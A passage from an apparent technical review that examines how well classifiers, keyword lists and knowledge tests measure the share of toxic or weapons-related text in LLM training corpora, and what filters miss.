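To test GPT-4o's labels, Mendu and colleagues needed a set of pages that included enough harmful ones. They used a deliberately broad prompt to narrow a million Common Crawl pages to about 50,000 candidates. They then chose candidates on each harmful topic and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two experts labelled every page independently, then discussed their disagreements.

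On these pages, GPT-4o's toxic label had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%. It was less accurate for hate and violence, with 73% precision and 61% recall, partly because it misclassified some pages that neutrally report a hateful statement. For self-inflicted harm, the recall was 83%, but the test set had only 12 toxic pages in that category, so the true recall could be between about 52% and 98%.

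These figures may be too high. Mendu and colleagues revised the prompt to improve its results on this evaluation set, although they also mention a separate development set. The test also leaves out most of the pages that the broad prompt rejected. In an earlier check, that prompt caught every one of about 200 harmful pages found through search engines, but pages that are easy to find by searching for a harmful topic may also be easy for a model to recognise.

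A larger problem is that the 491 pages are not a random sample of the web. The experts' toxic labels add up to 167 across the five categories. If no page is toxic in more than one category, about a third of the test pages are toxic, and GPT-4o wrongly marked about 6% of the others as toxic. It can't have made mistakes that often on ordinary pages, because it marked only 4.1% of Common Crawl as toxic in total. The harmless test pages were probably harder to classify than average, since many of them discussed harmful topics.

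The prevalence depends heavily on the false positive rate for ordinary pages, which nobody measured. Using the error-rate correction with a recall of 79%, we get:

| False positive rate | Toxic share of Common Crawl | Toxic share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The rate may also differ between corpora. If GPT-4o often mistakes neutral reporting for toxic text, it will do so more often in FineWeb, which has more news. Experts could have measured the precision directly by reading a few hundred randomly chosen flagged pages from each corpus.

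The estimate depends on the model even when the prompt stays the same. Mendu and colleagues gave their prompt to Gemma 2, which had a recall of 23% and a precision of 71% on the test pages. It therefore marked only about a third as many pages as GPT-4o did. A version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3% of the toxic pages. An audit with either of these models would have produced a much lower estimate of toxic text in the same web data.

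### A large count from an imprecise classifier

Minder and colleagues wanted to train a model on documents annotated with comments about their moral content, and they needed to find the harmful ones. They scored a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens from Dolma 3 with the SafeLM classifier, which gives each document a level from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). After deduplication, 4.7% of the documents scored 3 or higher, which they counted as harmful.

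They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the flagged documents. Of 975 that the classifier had rated level 5, Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms included website registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety sheets. Claude also lowered the scores of 85% of the level 3 documents and 98% of the level 4 documents.

We can use these results to correct the classifier's counts if the rescored documents were typical of their levels. The classifier put 1.0% of all documents at level 5. If 2.7% of those are really severe, they make up 0.027% of the corpus. Claude also moved 3 of 1,000 documents from levels 3 and 4 up to level 5, which adds about 0.011%. The corrected share of severe documents is about 0.04%, around 26 times lower than the classifier's figure.

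The published results don't allow an equally exact correction for the whole harmful group, because a document that drops from level 4 to level 3 still counts as harmful. Based on the shares of documents whose level Claude lowered, about 0.45% to 1.8% of all documents would still be at level 3 or above.

Neither correction includes harmful documents that the classifier put at levels 0 to 2. These levels contain 95.3% of the corpus, and Minder and colleagues did not check them. If one in 200 of these documents belonged at level 3 or above, they would add 0.48 percentage points and more than double the lower figure of 0.45%.

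Minder and colleagues set the threshold low because leaving a harmful document without a comment was worse than adding an unnecessary comment to a harmless one. That was reasonable for their experiment, but it means the 4.7% should not be read as the prevalence of harmful text.

### What term counts in the Apertus data establish

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed 57% of the tokens used to train Apertus, so they could search most of the corpus instead of a sample. Their reported indexing speeds imply that the index covers about 7 billion documents. They found at least one term from their list of chemicals in 2.96 million English documents and in about 1.5 million documents in seven other languages.

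These counts have no sampling error. They can show how often a term occurs in the indexed text and in which languages. If a search finds nothing, the exact term is absent from the indexed part, though it could still be in the other 43%. The index also accepts long phrases, so an investigator who already has a dangerous passage could search for copies of it, but the search would miss paraphrases and translations.

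A page that mentions a chemical may not contain usable instructions, and even a page about making it may leave out necessary steps. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that the most common terms on their list are widely known compounds and that most mentions of them would appear outside weapons instructions.

They consider the rarer terms more worrying because these are specific to weapons. Many of the matches for them were in languages other than English, so an English-only search would have missed them. Even these matches could include history, arms-control documents and safety advice.

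The count of 2.96 million is an upper limit on the number of English documents in the index that could contain instructions using one of the listed names. It does not cover instructions that use only a formula, a misspelling or a code word. To estimate the number of usable instructions, a chemist would need to label a random sample of the matches. If she found 2 among 1,000, the estimate would be about 5,900 documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 21,000. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues did not label such a sample, so the precision of their list is unknown.

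Their searches for offensive language matched about 1.25 billion English documents, nearly a quarter of the English part, against a list of slurs and derogatory words. This raw count is misleading because the list includes ordinary words about sex and death.

On a separate list of obscene words, three of the 91 French terms account for about 190 million of the roughly 200 million French matches. One of the three is also an everyday word in Spanish and Italian. Another matches a common first name because the index removes accents. If the search included text in other languages, many of these matches are not French obscenities.

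### Why the percentages are not comparable

The English chemical matches amount to about one document in 1,800, and the estimate for extremist text in Dolma is one in 2,000. These figures are similar only by coincidence, because the first is the share of documents that mention a chemical and the second is the estimated share that an expert would call extremist or hateful.

Studies can also get different figures for similar properties. Mendu and colleagues classed 0.2% to 0.3% of pages as toxic for hate and violence, four to six times the Dolma estimate, although Dolma draws heavily on Common Crawl and C4. The two studies differ in their definitions and in how much they checked their results. The four models had flagged 0.2% to 0.6% of the Dolma sample before GPT-4o mini and Mattheis checked the results. Mendu and colleagues did not recheck the pages behind their percentages, so the difference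 in checking alone could explain the gap.

The threshold can change a result as much as the definition does. With Minder and colleagues' classifier, the share of documents that count as harmful depends on the lowest level included:

| Lowest level counted as harmful | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| 1 (minimal) | 22.6% |
| 2 (mild) | 12.9% |
| 3 (moderate) | 4.7% |
| 4 (significant) | 2.0% |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% |

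A yes-or-no label also has a threshold, even if nobody states it as a number. When EleutherAI had a language model label text related to biological threats, it told the model to count borderline documents as positive. This suits a filter that should miss as little as possible, but it raises the count.

Some studies count sentences instead of documents. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, searched sentences from about 3 million Common Crawl documents for descriptions of social groups. They first matched keywords, then used a small model to remove false matches, such as a nationality used to describe food. More than 20% of the sentences about white people were negative, the highest share for any racial or ethnic group they compared. This is a share of the sentences that mention the group, so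 it can't be compared with a share of all documents.

Even with the same definition, the share of sentences that are hateful does not determine the share of documents that contain them. Suppose 1% of sentences are hateful and every document has 50 sentences. If the hateful sentences fill whole documents, 1% of documents contain at least one, but if they are scattered at random, about 39% do.

Document length can also affect toxicity estimates. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and using the highest score. If each harmless piece has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a page with 10 pieces has a 1% chance and a page with 100 pieces has nearly a 10% chance. A corpus of long documents would then appear more toxic than a corpus of short ones with the same kind of text.

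Counting tokens instead of documents gives long documents more weight. In the Dolma 3 study, harmful documents were 4.7% of unique documents but 5.5% of the tokens in the training set. The gap comes from both length and repetition, because the training set repeats some documents two to seven times to give the model more high-quality text.

Duplicate documents can change the harmful percentage a lot. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 different documents, of which 47 are harmful. If its developers include 100 of the harmless ones seven times each, the corpus grows to 1,600 documents and the harmful share falls from 4.7% to 2.9%, even though the number of harmful documents is the same. Researchers can count duplicates to measure how often the model encounters harmful material, or exclude them to measure how varied that material is.

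The same issue affects the Apertus counts. In one large part of the data, covering European languages, about 68% of the documents were duplicates, and the researchers built an index that kept only one copy of each document. If they searched that index, their counts for this part understate how often the model saw each term. That would conflict with their reason for using raw counts, which was that repetition affects what a model memorises.

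### Using one measure across several corpora

Researchers can avoid some of these differences by applying the same method to every corpus. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary of tokens by repeatedly joining pieces of text that often occur together, so a phrase that many spam pages repeat can become a single token, which makes it easier to notice.

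Zhang and colleagues found unwanted content in many of the corpora, in widely varying amounts, and the content in the Common Crawl snapshots changed over time. Computing token statistics from a sample takes much less work than reading every page. However, these statistics don't directly give the share of documents with unwanted content, because one page may repeat a token many times.

The *propella-1* project published more than three billion sets of whole-document labels for major corpora in English and 14 other European languages. Each set includes a content-safety label with five levels. Anyone can use these labels to compare the corpora under one definition, without paying to label the documents again.

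The accuracy of the safety label is uncertain for rare content. The developers tested their model on 3,000 documents, using Gemini 3 Pro's labels as the reference. If hazardous text made up one document in 2,000, a random sample of 3,000 would contain only one or two examples. The developers also report that they labelled a small number of problematic training documents by hand because some commercial models refused to label them. An audit that drops refused documents would miss some of the text it is meant to count.

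## What a filter leaves behind

A developer who wants to keep hazardous text out of a model can run a proxy over the training corpus and delete every document it flags. The model will still train on any hazardous documents the proxy missed, so the developer needs to know how many there are. In the chemist's corpus, deleting the 1 million flagged documents would remove 300,000 hazardous ones and leave 19,800.

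Counting or reading the deleted documents doesn't show how many hazardous documents the filter missed. As the earlier example of code words showed, the list could flag 1 million documents at the same 30% precision but miss about 340,000 hazardous ones instead of 19,800.

Even a small amount of missed text may matter. *DETER* (2026) uses medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text, in models with up to about a billion parameters. After training on filtered data, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The documents a filter misses are spread through training, not added at the end, so the same amount might teach a model less. *DETER* did not vary the quality of its classifier, so its results don't show how many missed documents would undo the filtering.

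### A keyword list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI filtered text related to biological threats out of a corpus of about 410 million web documents. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the topic, and EleutherAI dropped the terms that were also common in general biology, which left a list of 6,178. About 375 million documents, or 91.58%, contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter deleted all the others. The two-stage version ran a small classifier on them and deleted only those that scored above a threshold.

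In the two-stage version, the filter deletes a hazardous document only if both stages flag it:

overall recall = recall of the keyword list × recall of the classifier on the documents the list flags

Suppose a developer runs a classifier on the documents that the chemist's keyword list flags, and it recognises 90% of the 300,000 hazardous ones. The overall recall is 0.94 × 0.90, or about 84%, and 49,800 hazardous documents remain. A second stage can raise precision but not recall, because it never receives the documents that the list missed. Even a perfect classifier would leave 19,800 hazardous documents.

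EleutherAI reports that its keyword list had a recall of 98% on test documents. Most of the relevant documents were papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, or versions of those papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The test set also included web pages, but only ones the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Adding these pages raised the measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, exactly the rise expected if the list flagged every one. The test therefore shows that the list rarely misses papers on the topic, but it can't show how many relevant web pages the list misses, and the main corpus consists entirely of web pages.

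The amount of text removed depended heavily on the settings. The table covers the final phase of training, for which EleutherAI collected 89 million documents with extra scientific and instructional material.

| Filter | Share removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

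All three filters ran on the same documents, so the shares they removed can't all be estimates of how much of the text was hazardous. In the main phase of training, the keyword list alone removed 8.42% of documents, and the two-stage filter with the higher threshold removed 0.94%. EleutherAI used the keyword list alone in that phase for both of its main filtered models.

Many of the removed documents were harmless. EleutherAI's published examples include an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the 2020 pandemic, a news report on oil prices and a question about protecting software from copying. EleutherAI believes its filters have high false positive rates, which it accepted to miss as little as possible.

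Two-stage filtering in both phases used 0.83% as much compute as training. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples for the classifier, and scoring the documents took about 0.25%. If unflagged documents are as long as flagged ones, running the classifier on the whole main corpus would have taken roughly 2.6%. The keyword stage therefore saves a little over 2% of the training compute, but the documents it misses limit recall by an unknown amount.

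EleutherAI did not measure the precision or recall of its filters on the real training data, because labelling so many documents would be difficult. A sample would have given a rough upper limit on the number of relevant documents missed. If an expert read 10,000 random documents from the 375 million that passed and found nothing relevant, the rule of three would put that number below about 113,000. EleutherAI could also have run its classifier on a random million of those that passed, using less than 0.01% of the training compute, and asked experts to read the ones with high scores. This would find only the missed documents that the classifier recognises, but it would show whether the keyword list misses many of them.

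Developers of other filters have done this kind of check. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that turns social media posts into early warnings of cyberattacks. Two security engineers looked for relevant items that two of its filtering stages had dropped. They did not measure losses at earlier stages, such as collecting and grouping the posts, so their check does not give the recall of the whole system.

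### Anthropic's classifiers

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Searching for names from a list took the least computation, followed by a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. Another method used two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written definitions of harmful content.

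The harmful documents in the synthetic test set were Claude's answers to questions about weapons, and the harmless ones were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The prompted Claude model had an F1 score of 0.96 on this test, slightly higher than the 0.94 of the small model used for the full scan.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

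F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A classifier can't get a good score by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases. But an F1 of 0.94 could mean 94% precision and 94% recall, 100% precision and 89% recall, or 89% precision and 100% recall. The share of harmful documents missed could be anywhere from zero to 11%, even for documents just like those in the test.

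A bigger problem is that test sets usually contain far more harmful text than a real corpus does. Consider an invented classifier, unrelated to Anthropic's, and a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents. The classifier flags 940 of the harmful ones and 60 of the harmless ones, so its precision and recall are both 94%. Now suppose a developer runs it on a million documents of which 0.1% are harmful:

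| | Balanced test | Corpus with 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmful documents flagged | 940 | 940 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 60 | 59,940 |
| Precision | 94% | 1.5% |
| Recall | 94% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The classifier's error rates are the same, but the corpus has 999 harmless documents for every harmful one. The developer would have to delete about 6% of the corpus to remove 94% of the harmful text. Reaching even 50% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.09%. A test with 1,000 harmless documents can't confirm a rate that low, because even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

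Recall doesn't depend on how common harmful documents are, so the 94% recall would hold for the corpus if its harmful documents resembled those in the test. Chen and colleagues had some evidence that they did not, because the prompted Claude model did best on the synthetic documents but made the filter worse on real ones.

They also read samples of the documents their classifiers had flagged and found that these matched the harmful information they wanted to remove. This is good evidence about precision on the real corpus, which the synthetic test could not provide. They describe no similar review of unflagged documents, so recall there is unknown. They also do not report how many documents the filter removed.

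### Testing what the trained models know

Both groups also tested their filters by training models on the filtered data and asking them questions. If the filter works, a model trained on filtered data should know less about the topic than one trained on all the data. Both groups used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop weapons, which covers related science rather than actual instructions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

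Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one with filtering and one without, on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4 points. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points better than guessing, so filtering removed a third of that advantage. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code did not fall significantly.

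EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on the biology questions. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so it first had to deal with this flaw in the test. It removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when given only the options. It also made a second version in which a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the most probable one, so the model is never shown the options together.

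| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% |

All four filters clearly reduced the model's knowledge of the topic, with little or no loss of general knowledge. On the second version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

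EleutherAI also tested whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions. It gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on nearly 99,000 examples of that format. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap between them stayed the same. In another test, the filtered models relearned the topic much more slowly than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This suggests that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge. (The medical models in *DETER* recovered faster, but that study measured how well they predicted text, not how well they answered questions.)

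### Why a lower score does not give a count

These results are good evidence that filtering works, and EleutherAI infers from them that its filters have high enough recall. But a fall in the score doesn't show how many documents the filters missed.

One reason is that a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it. Suppose a model learns any fact that appears in at least ten documents, and a test covers 100 facts. Half the facts appear in 20 documents each and half in 1,000 each, for a total of 51,000 documents. A filter with 90% recall leaves two documents for each rare fact and 100 for each common one, so the model learns only the common facts and scores 50%. The model would also score 50% if the filter's recall were 60% or 98%. The filter could have missed anywhere from about 500 documents to more than 25,000 with no change in the score.

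EleutherAI's results are consistent with this. Its filters removed very different amounts of text, but the filtered models' scores are within about three points of each other. The test is also too small to rank the filters, because with 868 multiple-choice questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

How far the score falls also depends on the test's format. In EleutherAI's experiment, filtering with the keyword list removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing when the model could see all the answer options, and all of that advantage when it could not. The training data were the same in both cases, so the filter had missed the same number of documents.

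A more capable model might also learn from documents that had no visible effect on a weaker one. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger and had far more training data, scored 65%. If a developer used EleutherAI's filter on the training data for a model like Llama, that model might learn more from the documents the filter missed than EleutherAI's model did.

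A filter and a knowledge test can share blind spots, just as a proxy and a model judge can. EleutherAI took its keywords from a collection of papers that includes the sources of the test questions. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions both to generate harmful documents for testing their classifiers and to test the trained models. Such a filter might miss hazardous text on a subject that WMDP doesn't cover, and the knowledge test would not reveal the omission.

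The score can also fall because the filter removed harmless text. A model trained on less general biology will probably do worse on specialised questions, even if the filter missed many of the documents it was meant to remove. EleutherAI tried to limit this by replacing deleted documents with ones that were flagged by the keyword list but passed the classifier, which kept the amount of science in the data roughly constant.

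To convert scores into counts, a developer would have to train several models with known numbers of relevant documents left in the data. A single EleutherAI training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and the results might not apply to larger models. Reading 10,000 of the documents the filter kept would take about 167 hours and directly measure how many relevant documents in that sample it had missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering works against some unwanted capabilities, but that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data affect what a model can do.

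Testing the trained model is even less informative about toxic text. EleutherAI examined two small models from another group, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. That model was not consistently better at resisting attempts to make it behave harmfully. EleutherAI suspects that filtering works for precise facts because they come from a small set of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or comply with harmful requests. If that is right, a toxic model is weak evidence that the filter missed a lot of toxic text.

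### How much different filters agree

Another way to look for missed text is to run a second filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 100,000 English documents. It looked only at text that mentions people with entries in a public database. The filters were for toxic, hateful and sexual text, not knowledge of weapons.

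Three of the filters were toxicity classifiers. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, but only 35.8% of the Dolma classifier's. About 950 of the roughly 3,860 sentences flagged by profanity-check or the Dolma classifier were therefore flagged by both.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations, a method called *capture–recapture*. If profanity-check flagged the same share of all toxic sentences as it did of those the Dolma classifier flagged, its recall would be 35.8%. Since it flagged 2,155 toxic sentences, there would be about 6,000 in total (2,155/0.358), including about 2,200 missed by both filters.

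This estimate is fragile. It assumes that everything the filters flagged was toxic, but Stranisci and Hardmeier had no reference labels to confirm that. If half of the sentences each filter flagged were false alarms, and the two filters shared none of them, the same calculation would give about 1,500 toxic sentences, with only about 50 missed by both. But if both filters miss the same kinds of toxic text, their flags overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. Capture–recapture can suggest that a filter is missing a lot, but a developer still needs labels to find out how much.

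The most common matches for one word list were sexual words, while those for the other mostly concerned race and slavery. A developer who checked only for sexual content could conclude that the second list had poor recall, when it was measuring a different property.

Filters for text quality cannot replace filters for harm. One that favoured text similar to Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. Another, which favoured pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones, which raised the share of flagged sentences by about a quarter.

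The harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, although for some filters the difference was tiny. The list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For the Dolma classifier, the figures were 0.9% and 0.3%. Part of the gap comes from sexual content that the filters are supposed to remove, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Even so, a developer who checked only the total amount removed would not notice that the filter had changed who appears in the data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of audit to guardrail models, which screen a finished model's inputs and outputs.

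Deleting whole documents can also remove a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and proposes filtering individual tokens instead. Counting missed documents has a similar problem, because a long article with one hazardous sentence counts the same as a full set of instructions. A developer who also counted the hazardous tokens could tell these cases apart.

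Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only in general terms. EleutherAI found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. The data filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise mentions automated filters for sexual content and personal data, but doesn't give the number of documents removed or an estimate of how many the filters missed.
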